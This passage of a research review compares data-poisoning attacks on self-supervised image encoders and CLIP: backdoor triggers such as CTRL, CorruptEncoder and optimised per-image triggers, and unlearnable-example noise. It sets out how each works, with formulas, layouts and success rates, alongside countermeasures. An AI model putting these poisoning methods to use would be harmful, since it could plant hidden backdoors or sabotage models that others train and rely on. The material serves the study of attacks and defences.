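| MoCo v2 | Match two views, separate other pictures | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| BYOL | Predict one view's embedding from the other | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
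| MSF | Match a view with its partner and the partner's nearest neighbours | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| Jigsaw | Work out the order of shuffled pieces | 47 | 58 | 1% |
| RotNet | Identify the angle of a rotated picture | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of a picture | Under 20 | 82 | 2% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. MoCo v2, for example, scored 49.9% when clean and 50.1% on average when backdoored.

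Results varied widely around these averages. For BYOL, the attack produced 3,682 false positives with gas masks as the target but only 289 with vacuum cleaners. Each class had its own patch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the class from that of the patch. MSF gave only 14 false positives for Rottweilers, but its accuracy on patched pictures was 39%, compared with 54% for a clean encoder. The patch evidently changed many of its answers, though rarely to "Rottweiler".

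Saha and colleagues argue that Jigsaw and RotNet resist the backdoor because they don't match views. This explanation is reasonable, but the two methods also produced much weaker encoders, with about 20% accuracy on clean images, compared with 50% to 60% for the three view-matching methods. An encoder that learns little about images in general may also learn little about a patch.

Saha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for MAE's resistance to the backdoor, but they test neither. The first is that MAE doesn't match views. The second is that they fine-tuned its whole encoder on clean pictures, because it did poorly with a linear classifier on so few labels, and this could have weakened the backdoor. MAE wasn't fully immune, with 291 false positives for gas masks and 180 for ambulances.

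Training the linear classifier on 10% of the clean labelled data instead of 1% raised average false positives to 606 for MoCo v2, 1,872 for BYOL and 1,491 for MSF. The extra labels improve the classifier but leave the encoder unchanged, and a classifier that better recognises the target's part of the embedding space will presumably also assign more of the patched images there to the target class.

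The attack needs a fair amount of poisoned data. For MoCo v2, average false positives reached 1,683 at a poisoning rate of 1%, which means patching every picture of the target class. At 0.05%, or about 65 pictures, the backdoored encoder was almost indistinguishable from a clean one.

### Why the patch must appear in both views

The attack does not seem to work through crops that leave the patch in only one view of a poisoned picture, where matching the two views would tie the patch to the dog. Saha and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training code of MoCo v2 so that, for each poisoned picture, one view came from the patched version and the other from the clean version. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. They also added pictures from random classes with the patch in both views, so that the encoder would learn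 to detect the patch without tying it to any class, and the average was 47.

Detecting the patch helps the encoder match two views of an image when both contain it. If one view shows a dog with the patch and the other shows the same dog without it, the encoder can match them by ignoring the patch.

Two further experiments support the idea that co-occurrence with a category matters. In one, Saha and colleagues patched a random 5% of the training pictures, ten times as many as in the main attack. Accuracy on patched pictures dropped by about 5 percentage points, barely more than the 4.5-point drop the targeted attack caused in MoCo v2, and they did not expect any single class to dominate the errors.

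The other experiment used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and patched every Rottweiler picture. The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds: Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. The encoder had linked the patch to a region of the embedding space that several breeds share, so the predicted breed depended on the classifier's boundaries. Saha and colleagues used this effect to target a whole group of classes. They patched a tenth of the pictures in each of ten cat classes, and three kinds of cat became the most common wrong predictions.

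### Triggers that survive augmentation

Random cropping often removes a trigger patch from one of the two views, and in Saha and colleagues' own test such pairs contributed little to the backdoor. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, designed a trigger called CTRL that covers the whole image. Software first separates the image's brightness from its colour, since people notice small colour changes less. A discrete cosine transform then expresses the colour channels as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. The software strengthens two of these waves and converts the result back into an image. The added pattern repeats across the whole image, so almost any crop contains some of it, and people can't normally see it. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) similarly argues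 that a whole-image trigger lets the model perceive the original content and the trigger at the same time.

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified formula. Suppose that the embedding of a picture x with trigger r is a mixture of the two, with weight α on the trigger:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

If both views contain the trigger, their similarity is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

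where the plus sign marks the second view. Training increases this sum. The first term matches the picture's content across views and the second matches the trigger. The last term makes the trigger's embedding more similar to that of the content, which here is always the target category.

The formula doesn't fully explain the both-views result. If only one view has the trigger, the similarity is $(1-\alpha)f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha f(x)^\top f(r^+)$, which still contains a term linking the trigger to the category. The attack probably still fails because the encoder can reduce α to almost zero by learning to ignore the trigger, and no term rewards matching the trigger with itself.

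The account does make a less obvious prediction: a stronger trigger should eventually make the attack worse. Under idealised assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the expected similarity between a triggered picture from another class and a clean picture of the target class is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

for some small number ε. With ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.09 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.9 and 0.48 at α = 0.98. Beyond a certain strength, the trigger drowns out the category, and triggered pictures end up in a cluster of their own.

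Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For each image containing the trigger, they checked how many of its 100 nearest neighbours in the embedding space belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, that share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back towards 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, with a delay. In a supervised classifier, where the poisoned label ties the trigger to a class, success rose to about 100% and stayed there. This is the best evidence in their study that backdoors learned without labels depend on blending the trigger with the target class.

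Li and colleagues report in their abstract a success rate of at least 99% for a poisoning rate of at most 1%, but they reached 99% by making the trigger five times stronger at test time than in the poisoned training pictures. An attacker who can edit the test picture can do this, but a stronger pattern is also easier to notice. In the main results, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85.3% for SimCLR, 61.9% for BYOL and 74.9% for SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL. On ImageNet-100, it ranged from 20.4% to 39.2%.

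CTRL's success also depends heavily on the victim's training recipe. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reran CTRL with a better implementation of SimCLR. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 80% to 90%, and the attack success rate dropped from 85.3% to 32.2%. Li and colleagues had also left out blurring, which is part of the original SimCLR recipe and removes fine wave patterns that survive cropping. When Sun and colleagues added blurring in a test on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%.

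### Using random crops to link two things

Another group of attacks puts two different things in the same picture and relies on random cropping to separate them. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) uses this method for targeted poisoning, without a trigger. The attacker picks one picture, such as a photo of a stop sign, and wants classifiers to label it "speed limit". The attacker joins the photo to a real picture of a speed-limit sign, side by side or one above the other, and publishes the result. When one random crop falls on the stop sign and the other on the speed-limit sign, training pulls their embeddings together.

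The attacker needs some pictures of the target class but doesn't need to know the architecture, the loss function or the rest of the training data. Liu and colleagues report high success rates on the chosen pictures with no loss of accuracy on others. They could attack several pictures and several downstream tasks at once.

CorruptEncoder turns the same idea into a backdoor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, cut an object of the target class out of its photograph and pasted it, together with a patch, onto an unrelated background. Changing the background stops the encoder from linking the patch to scenery that recurs in the attacker's few source photos. They then worked out where to put everything. For a square crop of side s, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that one view lies entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability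 that the other view contains the whole patch and none of the object. The best layout maximises

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

where S is the shorter side of the background. The solution puts the object in a corner of a background about twice its width and equally tall, with the patch in the middle of the empty half. A vertical version works the same way.

Suppose a 100 × 100 pixel object sits on a 200 × 100 background with a 40 × 40 patch. A 70 × 70 crop has a 30/130, or 23%, chance of lying inside the object and the same chance of containing the patch without the object. Two random crops therefore form the ideal pair, with the object in the first view and only the patch in the second, about 5% of the time. Averaging over all crop sizes gives roughly 1%, or 2% if the two views can swap roles. Real cropping follows slightly different rules, but the example shows that only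 a small share of view pairs has this form.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, or 650 pictures, using only three source photos of the target class. They trained encoders with MoCo v2 and averaged each result over three runs. The attack success rate is the share of patched test pictures that a linear classifier put in the target class. It was 96.2% when the classifier used the same 100 classes as the encoder's training data, 89.9% on a different 100 ImageNet classes, 89% on a flower dataset and 72.1% on a dataset of pet breeds. The target class therefore doesn't have to be a category in the encoder's training data, since the attacker supplies the photos of it.

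One weakness is that the patch can pull the pasted object's embedding away from the rest of its class. An extended version of the attack uses 130 of the 650 poison samples to join the attacker's photos with other photos of the same class, which keeps their embeddings close together. On the second set of ImageNet classes, this raised the attack's success rate from 89.9% to 97.8%.

This explanation is consistent with Saha and colleagues' finding that a patch in only one view doesn't work, because the two experiments used different kinds of view pairs. Saha and colleagues took both views from the same dog photo, so the encoder could match them by the dog. In CorruptEncoder's ideal pair, one view shows only the object and the other shows the patch on an unrelated background. Little else connects these views, so the encoder can't match them while ignoring the patch, and the obvious way to reduce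 the loss is to give the patch and the object similar embeddings.

Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that their attack works this way. Its success rate peaked when the background was about twice the size of the object, as the formula predicts. When they changed the training code so that the second crop always fell close to the first, both views tended to contain the same thing, and the success rate dropped from 89.9% to 0.9%. The same change might not stop Saha and colleagues' attack, which works when both views contain the patch.

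### Optimising the trigger

Sun and colleagues suggest another reason why fixed triggers are weak. Alignment, the pull between two views of a picture, ties the trigger to the category. But training also spreads different pictures across the embedding space, an effect called uniformity. If 500 poisoned pictures have similar embeddings because they share a trigger, training pushes them apart, which weakens the link between trigger and category.

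Their attack, bi-level trigger optimisation, uses a small generator network to add a different faint pattern to each picture. No colour value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attacker doesn't know how the victim will train, so the method trains a stand-in encoder on poisoned data and improves the trigger against it:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[S\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_b}\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}(x;\theta)$$

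Here $g_\psi$ is the generator, $x$ an ordinary image, $x_r$ an image of the target class, $t_1$ and $t_2$ random augmentations, and $S$ a similarity measure. $\mathcal{D}_b$ is the poisoned dataset and $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ the two-view loss. The optimization alternates between training the stand-in encoder $f_\theta$ for some steps and adjusting the generator so that triggered images stay close to the target class despite that training. It occasionally restarts the encoder from scratch so that the trigger doesn't become specific to one network.

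At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack succeeded on 96.5% of ImageNet-100 test pictures for SimCLR, 99.8% for BYOL and 98.6% for SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 91.3%, 94.8% and 84.6%. The stand-in used SimSiam throughout, so the trigger carried over to two other training methods, SimCLR and BYOL. It also carried over from a ResNet-34 to a vision transformer, where success on ImageNet-100 was 82.7%. When the stand-in was not trained on poisoned data, success on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.0% for SimCLR and 17.4% for SimSiam.

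Sun and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity for the poisoned pictures during training. Their trigger led to better alignment than the patch and CTRL did and left the poisoned pictures less spread out, as their account predicts. The generator adapts the pattern to each picture, so the poisoned pictures don't all share one obvious feature. For the nautilus class, the pattern looked like tentacles. The trigger also spreads over the whole picture, and blurring did not weaken it.

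*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows that a successful backdoor can make an encoder give nearly identical embeddings to different pictures that carry the trigger. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder, the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29. The paper covers several ways of planting backdoors, including direct manipulation of training, so similarity this high may not be typical of encoders backdoored only through poisoned data.

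If uniformity is the obstacle, pushing different pictures apart more strongly should weaken the attack. SimCLR's temperature controls that push. At a temperature of 0.1, a non-matching picture with similarity 0.9 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with similarity 0.1, so training pushes hard against close neighbours. At 0.8, it gets only 2.7 times the weight. Sun and colleagues varied the temperature on CIFAR-10, and their attack succeeded 81.9% of the time at 0.8, 26.8% at 0.5, 12.2% at 0.2 and 10.2% at 0.1, which is close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

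That limit matters if it holds, because low temperatures are common. But the appendix also gives 0.2 as the temperature in the SimCLR run where the same attack clearly beat the older ones. Either one of these entries is wrong or the outcome depends on something else that differed between the runs. The MoCo results can't be used as evidence, because they include a 90.9% attack success rate for an encoder with no backdoor.

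### How the attacks compare

Three groups compared their own attacks with earlier ones on 100-class subsets of ImageNet. Li et al. and Sun et al. trained with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, so their results are given as ranges across the three methods. Zhang et al. used MoCo v2.

| Attack | Li and colleagues (1% poison) | Zhang and colleagues (0.5%) | Sun and colleagues (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 5.5–10.2% | 5.5% | 6.2–13.9% |
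| CTRL | 20.4–39.2% | 28.8% | 35.6–46.6% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 1.0–1.4% | 76.7% | not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | not tested | 96.2% | not tested |
| Bi-level trigger optimisation | not tested | not tested | 96.5–99.8% |

The groups agree that the original patch is weak and CTRL moderately strong on this kind of data. Their results for PoisonedEncoder differ because they tested it differently. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to link a patch with the target class, while Li and colleagues note that it targets specific pictures and can't be expected to work on arbitrary pictures with a trigger. Neither figure measures the targeted poisoning that Liu and colleagues designed it for. None of these comparisons includes both of the two strongest attacks, and each one's success rate comes from the group that invented it.

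The poisoning rates can also be misleading. One per cent of ImageNet-100 is about 1,300 pictures, as many as one class contains, and Sun and colleagues' attack put the trigger on every nautilus picture in the training data, so the encoder never saw a clean one. An attacker posting pictures on the web would have to compete with all the ordinary photographs of the same subject. CorruptEncoder is more realistic in this respect, because it needs only a few photos of the target and any backgrounds.

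Saha and colleagues' results give little support for their suggestion that a few hundred pictures might be enough even in a much larger dataset. In ImageNet-100, patching all of a class's roughly 1,300 pictures led to false positives on about 34% of patched pictures, averaged over ten classes. In the full ImageNet, which is ten times larger, patching the same number of Rottweiler pictures led to about 1,000 false positives among 50,000 validation pictures, or 2%. Part of the drop occurs because some of the errors go to other dog breeds, and the 2% figure comes from a single class.

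None of these studies trained a DINOv2-style encoder, and only Saha and colleagues used masked images. DINO-style training, like BYOL, matches views of a picture using a slowly changing second network, so there is reason to suspect that it is also vulnerable, but these studies don't establish how often an attack would succeed. The standard tests are still small. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) evaluates CTRL at 0.5% poison with SimCLR, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100 pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Poisoning 0.5% of DINOv2's 142 million training pictures would take 710,000 poison samples, which would also have to pass its curation.

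## Can poisoned images stop a self-supervised encoder from learning anything useful?

Availability poisoning tries to destroy a model's ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor leaves intact. In its most studied form, someone adds a faint perturbation to every image in a dataset before publishing it, so that the images look normal but a model trained on them does badly on clean ones. Researchers often call these images unlearnable examples, because the usual motive is to publish data without letting others train on it.

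The first methods targeted supervised classifiers. Error-minimising noise is made by training a stand-in classifier while repeatedly adjusting the noise on each image to reduce the classifier's loss. Once the noise alone is enough to predict the label, training puts little pressure on a classifier to learn what the picture shows. Adversarial poisoning starts from a classifier trained on clean images and changes each image until that classifier misclassifies it.

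Error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning mostly fail when the victim switches to contrastive training. He, Zha and Katabi (2022) tested both on CIFAR-10 in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*. Error-minimising noise cut supervised accuracy to 19.9% but left SimCLR at 91.3%, compared with 91.8% on clean images. Adversarial poisoning cut supervised accuracy to 8.7% but SimCLR's only to 81.5%. In *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that error-minimising noise lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

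The noise fails because its patterns follow the class labels. Pictures of ships share one kind of pattern and pictures of frogs another, so even a linear classifier can separate the classes by noise alone. SimCLR trains without labels, and a pattern that marks the class doesn't help it match two views of one picture. Its strong augmentations, such as colour distortion and conversion to grey, also remove some of the simpler patterns. A company could therefore get around the protection by training an encoder without labels and using the labels only for a linear classifier at the end.

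### Making the matching task too easy

He, Zha and Katabi's own attack, Contrastive Poisoning, applies the error-minimising idea to the loss that the victim actually uses:

$$\min_{\theta,\;\delta:\,\lVert\delta(x)\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\{x_i\}}\;\mathcal{L}_{CL}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a stand-in encoder, δ(x) is the perturbation added to image x, and $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ is the two-view loss. The limit ε is 8/255, the same as for Sun and colleagues' trigger. The optimisation alternates between training the encoder on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations to lower the loss further. This harms the victim's encoder because when the loss falls without the encoder having to recognise any objects, training doesn't push it to learn about them.

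The perturbation has to work after the images are augmented, so the program computes gradients back through the augmentations to the original pixels. This is possible for cropping, flipping and colour changes. Brightness adjustment, for example, multiplies each pixel by a factor, so the gradient is multiplied by the same factor.

Gradients also have to pass through both views. If the views are $v_1=t_1(x+\delta)$ and $v_2=t_2(x+\delta)$, the same δ appears in each, and its full gradient is

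$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L} + \left(\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{v_2}\mathcal{L}$$

Ordinary MoCo and BYOL code skips the second term, because one view goes through the slowly changing encoder. That is fine for training the encoder, but noise optimised this way is tuned to influence only one side of the match. When He, Zha and Katabi restored the second term, accuracy under attack fell from 74.8% to 55.1% for MoCo v2 and from 79.9% to 59.6% for BYOL.

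The attack has two versions. The sample-wise version computes separate noise for each picture and needs no labels. The class-wise version adds the same pattern to every picture in a class, so the attacker has to know the classes. For the results in the table, the encoder was trained on a fully poisoned dataset. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe then trained on the encoder's outputs for clean labelled images.

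| Dataset and method | Clean images | Random noise, same limit | Sample-wise poison | Class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3% | 61.0% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
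| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

These losses are large, but the encoders still learned or at least kept some useful information, since guessing would give only 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets. An untrained encoder would be a better baseline than guessing, because a linear probe can get some accuracy from random features, but the comparison doesn't include one.

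The damage carried over to other tasks. A SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 scored 43.1% on STL-10, another set of small photographs, compared with 78.2% for a clean encoder. With poisoned ImageNet-100, the drop on STL-10 was smaller, from 82.0% to 67.8%.

He, Zha and Katabi traced the effect to alignment between the embeddings of two views of the same image. The encoder gave the two views almost identical embeddings when the image was poisoned, but often placed them far apart when it was clean, sometimes at a cosine distance of about 1. It had apparently learned to match views by their noise. Saha and colleagues exploited the same weakness with a patch, but here the shared feature is in every picture and there is no target class.

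Sample-wise noise can do more damage than class-wise noise, but mainly to the training method used to make it. Noise made with SimCLR reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 44.9% but left MoCo v2 at 82.0% and BYOL at 85.4%. Class-wise noise made with BYOL reduced all three to between 56.9% and 61.8%. It also reduced supervised training to about 10%, because a pattern that marks the class is a shortcut for supervised models too. But a collector who has the labels can estimate a class-wise pattern by averaging the images in a class, and then remove it.

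### One perturbation against every kind of training

Someone who publishes a dataset can't know how others will train on it. Later methods therefore try to minimise the highest accuracy that any of several training methods can reach:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{k}\;\text{Accuracy}\big(\text{model trained by method } k \text{ on the perturbed data}\big)$$

Nobody can optimise this objective directly, because that would mean retraining every kind of model after each change to the noise. The three main proposals approximate it in different ways.

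Ren and colleagues kept the contrastive objective and added a term that makes the noise separable by class:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}$$

M is the number of classes, σ_i is the average distance of class i's noise patterns from their centre, and d_{i,j} is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. The term is small when each class's patterns are close together and far from those of other classes. This separation gives supervised training a shortcut, while the contrastive part provides the shortcut for contrastive training.

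Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, alternated between two objectives on a shared network. One step lowers the supervised loss on the perturbed images, and the other lowers a combined loss for alignment and uniformity, the two properties that Sun and colleagues tracked. They used these general properties instead of any one method's loss because noise tailored to SimCLR transferred poorly to BYOL. The highest accuracy that any of six training methods reached on CIFAR-10 was 41.7% with the shared network, compared with 84.1% when they used two separate networks.

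Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, dropped the contrastive loss altogether. They noticed that when a supervised classifier trains with SimCLR-style augmentations, its contrastive loss falls along with its supervised loss. So they returned to the two supervised recipes and strengthened the augmentations:

$$\min_{\delta}\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{SL}\big(\pi(x+\delta(x,y)),\,y;\,f\big)\right]$$

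where π is a random strong augmentation and $\mathcal{L}_{SL}$ the supervised loss. They call this version AUE. The counterpart built on adversarial poisoning, AAP, pushes each image towards the next class in the list or simply away from its own. Both take under three hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5 hours for Ren and colleagues' method, 16 for Liu, Backes and Zhang's and 48 for Contrastive Poisoning.

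Two of the groups ran all of these methods and got conflicting results. The figures below are the highest accuracy that any training method reached, so a lower figure means better protection.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, Liu et al. | CIFAR-10, Wang et al. | CIFAR-100, Liu et al. | CIFAR-100, Wang et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 95.5% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Ren et al., made with SimCLR | 88.3% | 79.5% | 68.5% | 40.6% |
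| Liu et al. | 41.7% | 61.8% | 16.5% | 27.0% |
| AUE | 64.8% | 58.6% | 63.2% | 19.2% |
| AAP, towards the next class | 48.6% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 21.3% |

Liu, Backes and Zhang included one training method that Wang, Zhu and Gao left out of this comparison, but that explains only part of the disagreement. On CIFAR-100, AUE left SimCLR with 61.1% accuracy in one study and 13.6% in the other. Each group found its own method best on CIFAR-100, where only the result in the last row of the table reproduced well. An owner who relied on one of these methods without testing it could badly misjudge the protection. Wang, Zhu and Gao report the most striking result, that AUE held every training method to 7.5% or less on ImageNet-100, but it is unconfirmed.

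### Spoiling the encoder or spoiling the classifier

The studies also differ in the data used to train the linear probe after the encoder is trained. He, Zha and Katabi used clean labelled images, whereas Wang, Zhu and Gao used the poisoned ones, arguing that a data collector would have no other images.

When Wang, Zhu and Gao used a clean probe, Contrastive Poisoning and Ren and colleagues' method did about as much damage as before, but AUE, AAP and ordinary adversarial poisoning did less. With noise derived from supervised training, the encoder still produces useful features for clean images, but a classifier fitted to the poisoned features doesn't transfer to them. The difference in probes probably explains much of why targeted adversarial poisoning left SimCLR at 48.4% accuracy in Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests, while He, Zha and Katabi measured 81.5% for adversarial poisoning.

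Similarly, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets* that supervised networks trained on unlearnable data learn useful features, and that reweighting those features can give high accuracy on clean images.

The poisoned probe is a fair test if a dataset will only be used for the classification task it came with. But people who train an encoder usually want to reuse it on new tasks, with their own labelled data for each. The clean probe is the relevant test for them, and the evidence of a damaged encoder on that test comes from methods that attack the contrastive loss directly.

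### Pictures with captions

Most supervised noise can't be applied to image-caption data because the data has no class labels. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adapted two methods that can be applied to it. The paper trained small CLIP models from scratch on poisoned data, then used clean images to search for their captions and measured how often a correct caption appeared in the top ten results (Hit@10). On Flickr30k, adversarial noise lowered Hit@10 only from 46.5% to 36.7%, while error-minimising noise lowered it to 9.6%. On the larger COCO dataset, error-minimising noise lowered it from 65.1% to 1.7%, so this method already worked fairly well on COCO.

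They argue that captions are too varied for image noise to predict easily. Their method, Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM), makes the captions more predictable by adding a few words to the front of each:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\min_f \mathcal{L}\big(I+\delta,\;T\oplus t\big)\right]$$

$I$ is the image, $T$ its caption, $t$ the added words and $\mathcal{L}$ the CLIP loss. The program updates the model, the noise and the words in turn. While updating the noise, it shuffles the original captions within the batch but keeps the added words with their images, which ties the noise to those words and not to the caption. It picks the words by estimating which replacement would lower the loss most.

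With three added words, Hit@10 fell to 3.8% on Flickr30k and 1.7% on COCO, compared with 1.0% and 0.2% for random guessing. The added words are easy to notice, as in "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs in the snow." Choosing from words suggested by a language model produced the more natural "There he saw a man and two dogs in the snow" but weakened the protection somewhat. In either case, a collector who spotted the pattern could cut the first few words from each caption.

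The most realistic test used faces. Liu, Jia and colleagues gave 200 celebrities new names, used a ResNet-50 to poison their photos and captions, and fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models on them. Without poison, the ResNet-50 ranked the right name for a new photo in its top ten 80.7% of the time, and the transformer ViT-B/32 did so 94% of the time. When the poison included three added words, the ResNet-50 dropped to 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance, but the transformer still reached 93.3%. The noise had transferred to the same transformer when it was trained from scratch, so the pretrained weights probably explain part of why the poison failed here. Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest that both the architecture and the starting weights were causes.

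### Washing the noise out

Pretrained weights also weaken the older supervised noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, report that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise reached only 18.5% accuracy. When they loaded pretrained weights and froze the first two of the network's four blocks, accuracy rose to 64.9%. With another kind of noise, it rose from 13.9% to 79.3%. They argue that the frozen early layers respond to natural image structure and filter out patterns that don't resemble it. They therefore propose noise that imitates such structure. Their analysis of the weakness covers supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle whether Contrastive Poisoning fails in the same way.

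A collector can also change the images or the training. The next table shows SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after several such attempts. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because He, Zha and Katabi used a clean probe and Wang, Zhu and Gao used a poisoned one. In this table, AAP is the version that pushes images away from their own class.

| Countermeasure | Contrastive Poisoning, sample-wise | AUE | AAP |
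|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 52.4% | 32.3% |
| Cutting out a square | 47.7% | 51.8% | 31.8% |
| Adding weak random noise | 54.1% | 60.5% | 48.0% |
| Light blurring | 47.8% | 69.1% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 80.9% | 77.5% |
| Cleaning images with a diffusion model | not tested | 83.1% | 79.9% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | not tested | not tested |

Adversarial training teaches the encoder to give similar embeddings to an image and slightly perturbed copies of it. It helps against every kind of noise here, but it makes training much longer and lowers accuracy on clean data. Matrix completion randomly deletes a quarter of each image's pixels and fills them in from the image's broad structure. This destroys fine noise and gave the best result He, Zha and Katabi found.

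The blurring row shows a weakness in AUE and AAP. Wang, Zhu and Gao left blurring out of SimCLR's augmentations, as Li and colleagues did when they tested CTRL. A victim who followed the original SimCLR recipe would have unknowingly undone much of the protection. Supervised training has equally simple remedies. For example, JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, raised supervised accuracy on AUE data from 18.9% to 84.9%.

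Neither study re-optimised its noise to survive these countermeasures, and an owner who expected blurring could presumably build it into the optimisation. But none of the countermeasures in the table requires knowing which noise was used, and the owner can't change the images once others have downloaded them. Raising the perturbation limit would strengthen the noise but visibly damage the images. Lowering it makes the noise much less effective. At 2/255, SimCLR still reached 85% to 87% accuracy when trained on images poisoned with AUE and AAP.

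### Mixing in clean images

In all the results so far, every image in the dataset was poisoned. He, Zha and Katabi also varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and, for comparison, trained on only the remaining clean images.

| Poisoning rate | Clean images alone | With sample-wise poison | With class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none left | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% |
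| 80% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

At high poisoning rates, sample-wise poison leaves the encoder less accurate than if the victim had discarded the poisoned images. At a 20% rate, accuracy is about the same with or without them. AUE and AAP weaken faster as the rate falls. With 5% clean images, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 69.7% on AUE data, and from 32.3% to 74.2% on data with the version of AAP that pushes images away from their own class.

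Newer noise may hold up better in supervised training. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a classifier trained on only the clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding the unlearnable half apparently lowered it to 69.68%. A data collector who can identify the unlearnable half could avoid this drop by leaving it out.

These numbers are discouraging for an attacker with only a few images. Carlini and Terzis needed only three poisoned pairs because their poison had to affect just one input. Here, each clean image teaches the encoder the features that the poison is meant to keep it from learning. Poisoning a fifth of DINOv2's training set would take 28 million images, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that even this many might do nothing more than take up space in the dataset. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at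 $1,000 covered less than 1% of any dataset they examined.

An owner who publishes a whole dataset is in a much better position, because they can perturb every file before release and already have the labels needed for the class-wise version. He, Zha and Katabi give the examples of a hospital sharing pathology slides and a weather service sharing satellite images.

People who own a small share of the training images may still get some of what they want. Someone who posts family photos usually wants to keep them from being useful, which is a more modest aim than ruining the model. The sample-wise results look good by that standard, since the poisoned images never added more than 0.2 points to the accuracy from the clean images alone. The class-wise results look worse, because at a 90% poisoning rate the poisoned images added almost 6 points, so the encoder was still learning from them. However,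 average accuracy over ten classes can't show whether a model has learned one person's face, and a collector with an older, unprotected copy of the same photos would have what the noise was supposed to hide.

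## What do models built on a poisoned encoder inherit?

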